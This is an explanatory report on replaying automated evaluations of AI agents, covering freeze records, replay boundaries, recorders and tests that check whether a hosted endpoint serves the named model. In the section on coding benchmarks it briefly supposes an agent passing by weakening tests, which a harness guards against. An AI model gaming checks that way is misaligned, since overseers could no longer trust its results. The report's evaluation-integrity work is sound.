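# Replaying an automated evaluation, and how replay differs from independent reproduction

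## The parts of an automated evaluation and three ways to check it again

An automated evaluation is a test in which an AI system attempts a task and a program converts what the system did into a score or a pass-or-fail result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, limits the term to tests scored "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". The scoring program may be a few lines of ordinary code or a language model working from a rubric.

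Replaying an evaluation means executing all or part of a finished run again. Developers do this to find out why a system failed and whether a repair would have helped, and outsiders do it to check someone else's reported result. A second execution of ordinary software usually goes like the first, but an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop and acts through software tools, often behaves differently when run again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives three reasons. A model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness, its tools can read data that has changed since the first run, and retries can alter how many times a step runs. Engineers therefore record more of each run than they used to and choose which part to execute again. As a result, "this evaluation is reproducible" can now mean several quite different things.

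### A refund, from task to verdict

A shop wants to test a support agent. A customer reports that one item on an order arrived damaged, and the agent must refund that item. The agent looks up the order, issues a 30-dollar refund and replies to the customer. A short program then checks whether the shop's refunds table holds one new 30-dollar row for that order. It does, so the run passes.

The candidate is the exact thing under test. Here it is the agent, which consists of a particular version of a language model, its instructions, its settings and the code that lets it act. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its surrounding code together. In other evaluations, the candidate is a model alone or a finished output such as a code patch.

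The harness is the software around the candidate that gives it the customer's message, carries out its actions and passes the result on for marking. The boundary between the two can be unclear because some agents come with their own code for running tools. Keeping an exact copy of both matters more than deciding where the boundary is.

A language model produces only text. To do anything in the shop's systems it has to emit a tool call, a request to run a named function with certain arguments, and wait for the harness to run the function and return a value. The refund run has two of these, the order lookup and the refund. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, writes each call as a triple of tool name *t*, arguments *a* and returned result *r*, and an execution as the ordered list

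(t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (t_L, a_L, r_L),

where *L* is the number of calls. That list, with any errors and retries left in, is the tool path. Had the refund tool timed out once and succeeded on a second attempt, *L* would be three, and both attempts would belong to the path.

The transcript of the run shows the messages and tool calls, but what happens next can also depend on the contents of the orders database, what the refunds table already held, the clock (if the shop accepts returns for only so many days), and the credentials that let the refund tool reach the payment system. These are all behaviour-affecting state. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known test of customer-service agents, the database is hidden from both the agent and the simulated customer, and only tool calls can read or change it. Each call is deterministic, so the same call on the same database returns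 the same answer and leaves the database in the same state. The simulated customer's wording varies from run to run because a language model plays the part. The benchmark has since grown from shops and airlines to telecom support, where the simulated customer has tools too, as *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, explains.

The evaluator is whatever turns the run into a verdict, such as code, tests, a judge model or a scoring rule. The shop's evaluator checks the refunds table, and its verdict is "pass". It checks the database because an agent can report a refund that never happened. Many evaluators have more parts. Anthropic describes an example for a refund task that also uses a language model to judge whether the agent showed empathy, checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, and limits the conversation to ten turns.

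The specification is the requirement the evaluation is supposed to test, in this case that the agent refund the damaged item on the order. People state a specification in words, and someone then has to write an evaluator for it. The specification and the evaluator are separate, and a complete record of the evaluation includes both.

### Three statements about the same pass

Suppose a second company is considering buying the agent and asks the shop what evidence supports the pass. The shop might hand over the agent's code, the model version, the full transcript, a copy of the database from just before the run, the evaluator and a page of instructions for repeating the run. This is a prospective replay path, meaning retained materials and instructions that someone could use to replay a run, though nobody has yet done so. It can show that the materials exist and that somebody could try a replay.

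Much of current good practice aims at this. NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep full logs of both the model under test and any judge model, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all the settings. A path can be detailed even if no one has yet followed it. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), a paper about AI agents in financial markets, sets out a replay protocol, including the findings that would falsify its claims, but states that the protocol "is prospective and contributes no result in this paper".

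A stronger answer is "We ran it again and it matched." This means somebody has restored the database, executed the run again and compared the new outcome with the old one. The executed replay receipt records that a replay ran, on what, under which comparison rule and with what result. It can show that one particular run, executed again under named conditions, came out the same in the respects that the rule compares. Those respects need to be stated because the shop could compare the verdict alone, the refund row, every argument of every tool call, or the wording of the reply, and a run might match on the verdict but not on the wording.

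Having what is needed to replay an evaluation does not guarantee that the replay will match the original. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, rebuilt each run's declared settings and executed the archived agent code again, twice per run. Only 42 of the 71 matched on printed output, database changes and verdict together. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), which describes a system for supervising AI agents that write trading strategies, counts a replay as verified only after its parts have executed and matched the original record. None of 44 records met that standard under one way of keeping the evidence, but all 44 did under a better organised one.

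Any such comparison includes checking that the thing replayed is the thing originally graded, and people use content hashes for this. A content hash is a short string that a public function such as SHA-256 computes from the bytes of a file. Identical files always give the same string, and files that differ in even one character almost certainly give different ones. Two people can therefore compare strings to confirm that they hold the same file, but a mismatch does not reveal what changed, and nobody can rebuild a lost file from its hash. *Reliable Before Profitable* compares hashes of the candidate's code and data. Zhu and Chang (2026) froze their specification for checking evaluation records before they wrote the checking program. They published the specification's SHA-256 hash in *ClaimReceipt*, so a reader can tell whether the text has changed since.

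The third possible answer is "Someone else tested the claim in another way and agreed." The second company might invent its own orders and complaints, write its own check, perhaps one that reads the payment processor's ledger, and find that the agent refunds damaged items there too. This is independent reproduction, a new test of the same claim that replaces the original run's code, data or evaluator. It can show that the claim holds without the parts it replaced. The testers must name those parts, because if the company wrote its own check but used the shop's test orders, its result would be independent of the original evaluator but would still depend on the original data.

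One project can support all three statements. Kim and Lee (2026), in *BTS-AgentBench*, built a pipeline that turns sensor logs from buildings into tasks for agents, and released instructions for reproducing it. They also reran the pipeline from frozen inputs and got the released files back byte for byte. They report what they describe as independent checks against the raw sensor data, covering all 89 test tasks from their main collection of buildings. These results concern the tasks and their reference answers, and don't show that a model would produce the same output on a second attempt.

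### Where a replay starts computing

Few replays recompute everything. A replay reads everything before a certain point, called the replay boundary, from the record and recomputes from there. What a match can mean depends on where the boundary is, and most replays use one of three positions.

The boundary can sit at the very end, so that only the marking runs again, which is called rescoring. The shop loads the saved refunds table and applies its check to it. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats rescoring as an ordinary step. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes scoring a saved log separately, which skips the generation phase and its cost. A match shows that the evaluator gives the same verdict on the same evidence, but not whether the agent would behave the same way again. Rescoring can still involve live computation. According to UK AISI's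 *inspect score*, the reference page for the command, rescoring uses the model endpoint recorded in the log, so an evaluator that relies on a judge model may call that model again for a new judgment.

Further back, the agent's own code runs again but receives stored responses. In the refund run, the code sends its first prompt and gets the model's recorded answer, a request to look up the order. It makes the lookup and gets the recorded order. *The Log is the Agent* (2026), an earlier paper by Yohei Nakajima, describes a system that hashes each request and serves the stored response when the hash matches one in the log. A match shows that the code between the model and the tools, such as the parser and the retry logic, still behaves as it did.

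In the refund case, if the refund tool also returns a stored answer, nothing writes a new row to the refunds table, so the evaluator has nothing new to inspect. The shop must either let the evaluator read the saved table or run the refund tool for real on a restored copy of the database. Liu and Lu took the second approach. They ran the apps but made no new model calls, because the model's contribution was fixed in the archived code. Replay also requires that somebody kept the model's responses. *Regimes* (2026), a paper on a self-improving question-answering system, acknowledges that outsiders can recompute its statistics from the saved outcomes but cannot regenerate those outcomes by replay, because its public files leave out the store of model responses.

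Zhu and Chang show why one study may need more than one boundary. In their simulated marketplace, some sellers follow a fixed script and others are language models. For the scripted sellers, the replay starts from the script and recomputes everything, and all 600 records matched. For the 792 records from the language-model experiments, the replay starts from the recorded offer and recomputes the buyer's choice and the scores. Those records also matched, but Zhu and Chang don't claim that calling the model again would return the same text.

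With the boundary at the beginning, the replay calls the model live. The shop restores the database, sends the customer's complaint again and lets the agent act again. This is the only one of the three replays in which the model does anything new, and its result is the hardest to interpret, because the model may phrase its reply differently, look up the order twice, or fail. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of attempts, which would succeed three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time. The same agent would turn a recorded pass into a fail on one rerun in four, even with nothing wrong in the record or the evaluator. Qin and Tong (2026) go further in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, arguing that a fresh run answers a new question because it produces new evidence and cannot reconstruct the historical event. That seems right for anyone checking a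 published number, though a developer who wants to know whether the agent still works may care more about the new question.

A live rerun is still not an independent reproduction, because it uses the shop's orders, harness and evaluator and inherits any mistakes in them.

### The words and how authors use them

Authors do not agree on names for any of this. Consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation are also "only beginning to emerge", according to the US standards agency NIST in its announcement of the draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, Nakajima (2026) lists seven different assertions that "replay" can refer to, including that the files are identical byte for byte, that the agent took the same path, that it reached the same decision, and that the outside world is as the record implies. A system can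 satisfy some of these and fail others.

Khatchadourian uses "replay" for a repeated execution followed by a comparison, which includes live reruns. Qin and Tong use it for deriving a published conclusion again from frozen evidence, without running an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the word for restarting a run from a step the developer has deliberately changed, and Chawla and Koul likewise replay recorded failures with new code in selected places. Both methods are good ways to test a repair, but the candidate is no longer the one the evaluator graded.

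"Independent" is used just as loosely. In *EULER* (2026), a system for mathematical discovery, "independent replay" means compiling the same source files again, or running a fixed checker, in an isolated environment. *EPOCH* (2026), also concerned with machine-made discoveries, extends "replay" to include rebuilding the target with a different program, which is much closer to a reproduction. *PACE* (2026), on security rules for agents, uses stored model outputs in its ordinary replay but reports a live rerun as a "non-deterministic replication". Khatchadourian uses "replication" more strictly and does not count two of his own studies as independent replications because they share records. Scientific bodies have official definitions of reproducibility and replicability, which bear mainly on what makes a reproduction independent.

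From here on, "replay" means executing all or part of a recorded run again with its recorded candidate, inputs and state, wherever the boundary lies. A run with altered agent code tests a new candidate. "Prospective replay path", "executed replay receipt" and "independent reproduction" keep their meanings from the refund example. They are plain descriptions, not terms established by any standard or paper. Where a source uses one of these words in another sense, this report also gives the source's own word.

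## Fixing which candidate was graded and by which evaluator

A replay of the refund run has to start with the agent that passed. The shop's report probably names that agent and its model, but the names aren't enough to identify them, because people can change what a name refers to without changing the name.

### When the name stays and the candidate changes

Many agents call a hosted model, one that runs on a provider's servers, through an alias, a short name that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. If the shop records only the alias in March and the provider repoints it in May, a live rerun in June tests a different model, even though no file at the shop has changed.

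A dated version name is better, where the provider offers one, but two copies of the same version can still behave differently. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve one model with materially different capabilities, for example by limiting how much text it can take in or by quantising it (storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory). Faults in the serving software can also degrade a model. NAAIMES advises evaluators to try the model on a small exploratory set, which it suggests should have two to five items, and compare the results with published scores. This will catch a badly broken model but little else. A degraded model that gets 60 percent of items right would still answer at least four out of five correctly about a third of the time.

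An agent's name also covers its tool descriptions, the short texts that describe each tool to the model. Suppose somebody at the shop shortens "Refund one item on an order" to "Refund an order". The model and the refund code haven't changed, but the agent might now refund the whole order. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes recording the prompt, model version, inference parameters, tool configuration and permissions before a run and holding them fixed until it ends. A record made afterwards may instead describe whatever is installed by then.

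Hashing a finished output such as a code patch identifies what was submitted, but the harness may alter the patch before grading it. A coding benchmark typically runs a project's tests on the patched code, and a harness might drop any edits to the test files so that an agent can't pass by weakening the tests. The verdict then applies to the filtered patch, which may never have been saved as a separate file. A usable record needs the hash of the submitted patch, the hash of the graded patch and the version of the filter.

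An evaluator can misgrade an unaltered patch if the test environment is set up incorrectly. In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) checked their grading code on five repair tasks, using a known correct patch and a do-nothing patch for each. These controls initially gave wrong results because the harness had not put the official tests in place before applying the patch. After the team fixed the harness, all five correct patches passed and all five do-nothing patches failed, and the team recomputed 31 rows of results.

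In their main set, none of the 20 patches from Qwen, a family of open models, could be applied to the code, so none reached the tests. In a separate compatibility check, one patch from Qwen and one from Google's Gemma applied but then failed. Recording both outcomes only as "fail" would hide the difference.

### A freeze record, field by field

Zhong and colleagues attach a freeze record to every run they report. It lists the versions and hashes in use when they released the results. Their suite combines WebArena Verified, in which agents work on websites; a slice of SWE-Gym, in which they repair software; and MiniWoB++, a set of short browser exercises. They use "driver" for the language model or script that generates the actions. A task manifest is the file that describes a task, including its starting environment, how to reset it and which evaluator applies.

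The paper supplies the fields in this table, and beside each is an example of an error that could go unnoticed without it.

| Field | Error that its absence could hide |
|---|---|
| Suite version | Two runs come from releases with different tasks. |
| Task-manifest hash | Somebody rewords a task, and the replay sets the new one under the old number. |
| Driver identifier and version | New retry code rescues a run that the old agent would have failed. |
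| Model and backend identifier | A different model, or different serving software, produces the answers. |
| Prompt-template hash | An added instruction raises the score, and the model gets the credit. |
| Action-parser version | A stricter parser rejects replies that the old one accepted, so the agent seems to have got worse. |
| Environment snapshot or image digest | A library update changes how a tool behaves. |
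| Repository commit | The patch meets code in which somebody has already fixed the bug. |
| Evaluator version | A changed test turns a fail into a pass. |
| Schema version | A log field switches from dollars to cents, and the comparison misreads it. |
| Replay-harness version | A fault in the replay program looks like a change in the candidate. |
| Operating-setting label | Results from an idle system and an overloaded one end up in the same average. |
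| Seed policy | Somebody tries many random seeds and reports the best run. |

The action parser is the code that turns a model's text into an action. On MiniWoB++, every action from Mistral's Ministral model was invalid, while Gemma produced no invalid actions. Zhong and colleagues label the Ministral rows a diagnostic of the parser and the model. That label is sensible because a score of zero could mean either that the model cannot do the tasks or that the parser cannot parse its replies.

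The suite also provides evidence for the operating-setting label. Zhong and colleagues compared two ways of managing a batch of web runs. One filters out invalid or outdated samples, and the other changes how many agents run at once when runs queue up for marking. In one comparison, the sample filter scored higher on an undisturbed system (0.052 to 0.045) but lower under moderate load (0.035 to 0.045). The order reversed in all 12 comparisons, which covered two serving programs, two seeds and three budgets. The study used only nine tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but anyone reading the scores without the label could easily choose the wrong method.

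In this suite, a run cannot support the paper's numbers if it lacks driver details, a complete trace or a final verdict. Of 2,114 indexed rows, 930 were accepted. Of the 1,184 excluded rows, 913 were not marked for use in the paper, and the other 271 lacked labels needed for one kind of claim. These counts are therefore little help in estimating how many real mix-ups a complete record would catch.

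The list also lacks separate fields for tool descriptions and for sampling settings such as temperature, so those are fixed only if the driver version or the prompt template happens to cover them. The suite's fuller driver metadata adds a hash of the model revision "when available". Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can compute that hash, but a customer of a hosted model usually has only the model's name.

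### Replay classes R0, R1 and R2

Each task manifest also assigns the task to a replay class, which determines what material the suite freezes.

R0 is statistical replay, which the suite uses for MiniWoB++. It keeps summary statistics and the settings of the program that collected them. Someone can compare pass rates or timings with the originals, but cannot trace a single run step by step.

WebArena Verified (R1) keeps the recorded events, the browser session's configuration and a frozen evaluator. Replay took about 6 milliseconds on average, compared with 7 seconds for live execution.

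The software repairs are in class R2, which keeps the manifest, a snapshot of the repository or a reference to one, and a frozen version of the tests. With these and the saved patch, someone can restore the code, apply the patch and run the tests again.

Zhong and colleagues say that the classes mark what is reproducible for each family and do not rank the tasks by difficulty. The model is not frozen in any of the classes, so a match under R1 or R2 is evidence about the evaluator and the environment.

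### The evaluator is part of the run's identity

If somebody loosens the shop's check from exactly one new refund row to at least one, an agent that refunds the customer twice will pass. The verdict changes even if the agent and the saved table stay the same, so a record of the verdict needs to identify the evaluator as precisely as the candidate.

For a code benchmark, fixing the evaluator starts with recording the exact list of tests. If the maintainers remove three faulty tests, an old patch may start to pass. NAAIMES recommends numbered versions for evaluations, with a major number for design changes and smaller ones for additions and bug fixes. These numbers are convenient for people, but a bug fix can change a verdict as easily as a redesign can, so a replay also needs the code commit or a hash.

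A judge model raises the same problems as a candidate model. It may be called through an alias, and its verdict depends on its own prompt and settings. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical fixes for unreliable judges leave a more basic problem unsolved, the lack of standard, transparent and reproducible practice, and offers a structured format for designing and reporting such evaluations. The rubric needs a version too. NAAIMES allows evaluators to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, as long as they document each change. Without that documentation, a reader could not tell whether two transcripts in the same folder were graded with different versions of the rubric.

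A parser often extracts the answer from the candidate's reply before it is scored. Khatchadourian found that when the parser in his own financial experiments could not find an allowed decision in a reply, it filled in the last label on the list, which was "investigate" for one task and "quarantine" for the other. The logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. An agent that produced unreadable replies every time would have appeared perfectly consistent, and a replay through the same parser would have shown the same consistency.

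The result can also depend on the aggregation rule, which combines several attempts into one result. If the refund agent passes once and fails twice, pass@3 gives a pass because at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A majority rule gives a fail, and the mean gives 0.33. For this reason, NAAIMES asks evaluators to document both the metric and the method of aggregation.

### What official guidance asks for

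NAAIMES calls for much of the information in the freeze record. It adds the provider and some settings that Zhong and colleagues do not list separately, such as the model's reasoning effort and whether its safeguards were on. It also calls for each log to be tagged with its purpose, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for the final test.

But the NAAIMES list of what to record alongside the logs does not include an environment image, an action parser or a random seed, probably because the guide leaves out agent evaluations, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. Replaying an agent's run requires the items from both lists.

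The guide builds on NIST's voluntary draft guidance, AI 800-2, which covers agents. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its announcement describes sections on running evaluations and reporting results, but does not specify which fields to keep.

The fields needed for a rerun don't give a reader all the information they need. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting results, scores reproducibility separately from completeness of reporting, which also covers the benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations. The second company could have everything it needs to repeat the refund run and still not know whether the test was meant to cover orders from abroad.

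### Testing whether the served model is the named one

For a hosted model, the identifier in the freeze record is the provider's claim about which model it served. Providers and resellers have a reason to substitute a cheaper model, since the customer sees only text. Researchers have therefore built statistical tests that compare an endpoint (the address to which a customer sends requests) with the model it is supposed to serve.

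Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that models have habits. Asked to pick a random number from a list, a model tends to favour certain numbers, and different models have different favourites. The test puts a few such questions to the suspect endpoint many times and compares the spread of answers with that from a trusted endpoint. Its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are the same for every question *x* and requested configuration *c* in the test set *Q*:

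P_sus(· | x, c) = P_ref(· | x, c) for all (x, c) in Q.

The test then combines the evidence from all the questions into one approximate p-value. An audit takes five questions and 250 requests, and it cost less than five US cents for the four models whose costs the team calculated. Miao and colleagues report high detection rates at a nominal false-alarm level of 5 percent across 16 models, which make 240 ordered pairs of advertised model and substitute. However, a changed system prompt or decoding setting can also trigger a rejection when the endpoint is running the advertised model, because the test examines the endpoint's behaviour and cannot identify the cause of a difference.

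A provider might also swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is aimed at this case and requires a local copy of the advertised model. The tester runs each returned response through that copy and measures how surprising each token (a word or piece of a word) is, as −log of the probability that the copy gave it. For a response of *L* tokens, the score is

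z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where each sum runs over the *L* tokens, sₜ is the surprise of token *t*, Hₜ is the surprise the copy would expect at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. A response that the advertised model wrote should score near zero. One from another model often contains choices that the copy finds odd, which push the score up.

Honest providers complicate this by choosing different temperatures and other settings, usually without documenting them. These choices tend to shift the whole batch of scores, whereas a substitute produces individual outliers. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's scores sum as close to zero as possible, then counts the responses that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold that allows for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

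With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest endpoints. When 10 percent of responses came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, the test never detected the substitute, even with 400 requests. That substitute was an earlier Qwen model served from its developer's own platform, and the test detected the same model 69 percent of the time when another provider served it. The 26 endpoints exclude ten that used heavily compressed weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. An evaluator would want to know about any of these practices, whether or not they count as cheating.

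Older tests have better reported error rates, but on an easier task. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of deceptive claims by unofficial model services, measured error rates for two of these tests. LLMmap, which sends a set of diagnostic prompts, had a false-positive rate of 3 percent and a false-negative rate of 5 percent. Model equality testing, which compares samples of output from two sources, had rates of 4.67 and 18.67 percent. An adapted version of model equality testing detected none of the 10 percent substitutions in API-TAIL's main controlled settings once its threshold had to tolerate the same honest variation.

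Even the lower error rates can produce many false accusations when few endpoints are dishonest. If one endpoint in 20 is dishonest, a test with LLMmap's error rates would correctly flag 4.75 percent of all endpoints and wrongly flag 2.85 percent, so three out of every eight accusations would be false. A dishonest provider may also recognise the test questions and answer those with the genuine model. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) shows that, for services that return only a predicted label, test questions that are more sensitive to tampering are also easier to tell apart from ordinary ones.

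Timing also complicates a replay, because an audit in June shows what an endpoint serves in June, while the verdict may date from March. The shop could have asked Miao and colleagues' questions in March and stored the answers for comparison after a suspected change of alias. API-TAIL works from prompts and returned text, so someone could in principle apply it to the saved transcript if the model's weights are public.

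### What a hash can establish

Most of the other fields are hashes and version numbers. A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but a mismatch may not matter. Khatchadourian notes that reordering the fields in a tool's input changes the bytes but may make no difference to the tool, while a changed account number usually matters. People who compare such records have to decide beforehand which differences to ignore.

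Zhong and colleagues keep credentials and unredacted request logs out of their public release, and in some cases publish a hash or other metadata instead. An auditor can check the original log against a published hash only if the team has kept the log and hands it over.

Even a matching hash does not prove that the harness used those bytes. In Khatchadourian's study, the logs for Anthropic's models recorded a temperature of zero, but the requests omitted it, so the models ran at the provider's default. A hash of those logs would match at every later check even though the logs were wrong. His remedy is to record both the requested settings and the settings the program sent. Zhong and colleagues similarly hash the prompt, the raw output and the parsed action at every step of a run. This ties the record more closely to the execution than a single hash of the template would, but a reader still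 has to trust that the harness logged what it sent.

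## Recording the tool path and serving it back

A complete freeze record identifies the agent and the evaluator but does not contain the model's replies or the tools' outputs, which must be saved during the run. Record-and-replay software saves them and later returns them to the agent's code, which can then run again without the model, the orders database or the payment system.

### From request to stored response

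The refund run contains five exchanges, three with the model and two with the tools. A recorder sits between the agent's code and the model and tools it calls. It passes each request on, then writes the request and response to a file along with their place in the run.

To replay the run, the shop starts the same code with the same complaint, and the recorder answers all five requests from the file. The agent produces the same reply without transferring any money.

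The recorder has to preserve the sequence of exchanges because the same request can get different answers. Suppose the agent looks up an order before and after a refund. The two requests are identical, but only the second answer shows the refund. Bernstein's *deterministic replay*, a documentation page for software that coordinates agents, describes the usual solution, which is to write one line per call and answer repeated requests with the recorded responses in sequence.

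Programmers used this technique before anyone applied it to agents. The debugger rr, which O'Callahan and colleagues described in 2017, records what a Linux program receives from the operating system and feeds it back later, so a programmer can step through the same rare crash as often as needed. The makers of agentrr describe it as rr for AI agents.

Debuggers like rr capture a whole execution, but most agent recorders save only the exchanges with models and tools. The code between those exchanges runs again during replay and has to do what it did the first time. If it puts the current time in every prompt, the first request of the replay will differ from the recorded one. ActiveGraph, the system in *The Log is the Agent*, forbids agent code to read the clock, draw random numbers or create identifiers directly. The code has to take these values from the recorded event or from a generator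 that always gives the same sequence. The software doesn't enforce this rule in advance, so code that breaks it runs normally the first time, and a strict replay then stops at the first event that differs.

### Three places to put the recorder

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a tool that records an agent's web traffic by routing it through a proxy. The proxy is a program that decrypts each message, saves it and sends it on. The developer doesn't have to change the agent, which can be written in any programming language. During a replay, agrepl blocks all outbound network access, so a request that is missing from the record can't reach the real service.

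A proxy misses whatever doesn't cross the network. If the shop keeps its refunds table in a file on the same machine, the refund tool writes to that file directly. The proxy won't record the write or stop the tool from writing a second row during the replay. A proxy can also record one call as several. When a model provider is busy, the client library (the package that the agent's code uses to call the model) may retry twice by itself, so the proxy records three requests when the agent's code made one call.

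*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that hooks into the OpenAI and Anthropic client libraries and into MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. The recorder saves each call as the agent's code made it and tags any separate network attempts as belonging to that call. Earlier releases did not make this distinction, so their sealed files still contain a doubled count of model calls.

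The hooks miss calls made through anything they don't cover. NovaFabric can serve the main OpenAI and Anthropic functions from its record but refuses some others, including one of Anthropic's streaming functions. It can serve an ordinary Python tool only if the developer has declared it as one. If the developer started the recording from inside an agent framework, the file contains no command to run again, so NovaFabric refuses to replay it.

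Errors in the recorder also cause gaps. NovaFabric lets the agent continue when a hook fails, and counts the lost records in a separate health file. That is sensible for an agent serving customers, but an evaluation team using the same software has to read the health file before relying on the record.

Chawla and Koul's system, Chronicle, records a run from inside the agent's own code. The developer adds a one-line mark to each function that calls a model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. Each time a marked function runs, Chronicle saves its input, its output, and details such as the model version. On replay, the third call to a function gets that function's third saved output. If the code calls a function more or fewer times than in the recorded run, the replay stops with an error.

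This method depends on the developer marking the right functions. An unmarked call to a model or a clock runs live, and the count check doesn't detect it. The check also counts each function separately, so it can miss a change in their order. If a new version of the refund agent issued the refund before looking up the order, each function would still run once and the counts would match. Chawla and Koul say that a digest of the call order would fix this with little overhead, but the version they evaluated doesn't have one. Their replay also can't yet re-raise a recorded error, which matters when the refund tool timed out in the original run and then succeeded on a retry. NovaFabric does re-raise recorded errors from the model libraries.

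With all three recorders, an unrecorded call may run for real during the replay. agrepl blocks the network, so an unrecorded network call fails visibly. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so it would be safer for the shop to run it on a machine that can't reach the payment system.

### When two requests count as the same

A recorder that looks up responses by content needs a rule for deciding when a new request matches a stored one. It usually computes a key, a short string derived from chosen parts of the request, and treats requests with the same key as the same. Mudasiru writes this matching function as K(s). The parts chosen for the key determine what the replay can detect.

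If the key leaves out too much, different requests get the same answer. Tessl's *request matching*, a copy of the documentation for the Python recorder VCR.py, lists the default fields as the request method, the parts of the web address and the query string, but not the request body. That works for many websites, but an agent typically sends every prompt to the same address and puts the text in the body, so even a completely rewritten prompt would match the old one. In the forum post *Server replay with POST*, a user of the network tool mitmproxy reports that the replay returned stored responses in the order they were captured, whatever the new requests contained.

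If the key includes more fields, harmless differences can prevent a match. The Python test recorder standin puts a request's fields into a standard form so that their order doesn't affect the match. Timestamps and request numbers also need handling because they change every time.

Some misses are correct because the candidate's configuration has changed. Bernstein's first key used only the model name and the prompt, so a request could match a recording made at a different temperature. Its developers then added the provider, the temperature and the maximum reply length to the key. Every older recording stopped matching, and users had to record their runs again.

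*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper about debugging multi-agent systems, describes a replay that returns a stored result only when the new request has the expected content at the expected point in the run. The replayed part is guaranteed to follow the recorded history if the system's own code is deterministic and the relevant external state has been restored or isolated.

### What a fidelity of 1.0 measures

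Mudasiru reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 for agrepl over 250 replays of five workloads, and a 98.3 percent drop in the median time per step. Both results arise because replay in agrepl is, in the project's words, "a lookup, not a re-execution." The steps take less time because reading a file is much faster than waiting for a model.

A replay from stored responses doesn't run the model, so the perfect score is evidence about the recorder and the code between requests. An agent that succeeds in three out of four live attempts would still pass all 250 replays if the recorded attempt succeeded.

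The 250 replays without a failure are weaker evidence than 250 independent trials would be, because they average 50 per workload and repeated lookups in the same file are almost bound to agree. If the trials were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. Replaying 250 different programs would show more about where the recorder fails.

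*Proof of Execution* (2026), a paper on verifying the actions of AI agents, limits its replay theorem in the same way. The theorem guarantees the same final result and the same changes to stored state if the interpreter is deterministic and no hidden input affects the run. The paper calls this internal consistency under the recorded context and does not claim that the outside world still resembles the recorded one.

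Chawla and Koul tested what happens when every response comes from the record. They built six small incidents in which a tool does something unsafe, such as issuing a refund whose amount is really the order number. They then repaired each tool and made 192 copies of the repaired tools, each with one small deliberate change to the code. Tests that served everything from the record detected none of the changes, because the tool's code never ran. Tests that served the first model reply from the record and ran the tool live detected 51. No test built on those recordings could have detected 110 of the other 141, because the recorded input never reached the changed code or the change did not affect the decision. The remaining 31 changed only details that the tests did not check by design.

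These are small, constructed examples with simulated models, and the same people wrote the faults and the tests. But the result about full replay doesn't depend on that, because a tool's recorded answer stays the same even if someone has since repaired the tool.

### When the record has no answer

Suppose the shop edits the agent's instructions so that it must confirm the customer's identity before any refund. It replays the old run with a live model, taking only the tool answers from the record. The model now makes a tool call to check the customer's identity. The record contains no such call, so the replay has diverged, and the software has to stop, make a live call, or return the closest recorded answer. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of responses isn't enough once an agent can make different calls, and that an experiment needs a stated rule for unmatched ones.

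Stopping is often called failing closed. NovaFabric does this by default in what it calls mocked replay, which runs the recorded command again and serves model and tool results from the file. Any divergence ends the replay with an error code and a record of the mismatch. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, divergence includes a model call with no recorded response, a tool call that matches nothing, and a recorded response that the replay never used. Checking for unused responses catches skipped steps. If a changed agent issued the refund without looking up the order, each request it made might still have a match, and only the unused lookup response would show that a step was missing.

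When standin finds no matching recording, it returns an error that names the closest one and lists the fields that differ. A developer can then see whether the agent asked for another order or only sent a new timestamp.

If a request has no recorded response, calling the model live lets the replay continue. ActiveGraph does this by default when it loads a run. If a developer has edited a prompt, ActiveGraph sends the new request to the model and makes the response part of a new run. NovaFabric has a permissive setting that still records divergences but treats them as warnings. Under that setting, NovaFabric sends a call to a model function to the real provider if it can't serve the call from the recording.

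Live tool calls carry more risk, since a replay of the refund run could pay the customer another 30 dollars. NovaFabric therefore sorts unrecorded tool calls by what they can change. Calls with no effect may always run, while calls that only read data, calls that write data, and calls with effects outside the system each need a separate permission. NovaFabric treats every unmatched MCP call as having unknown effects, which requires its own permission. The operator can also forbid a call in the replay's settings file, and the permissive setting doesn't override that. In ZenML, by contrast, leaving out the tool policy applies the server's default and may execute live tools, according to the documentation page *replay and overrides*.

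Even when a live call is safe, everything after it belongs to a new run that shares only its beginning with the old one. This is useful for testing a repair, and *Repair or Resample?* uses recorded results up to the repair and live execution after it. ZenML recommends first replaying the session unchanged, because if that replay already differs from the original, a difference after the repair may not be due to the repair.

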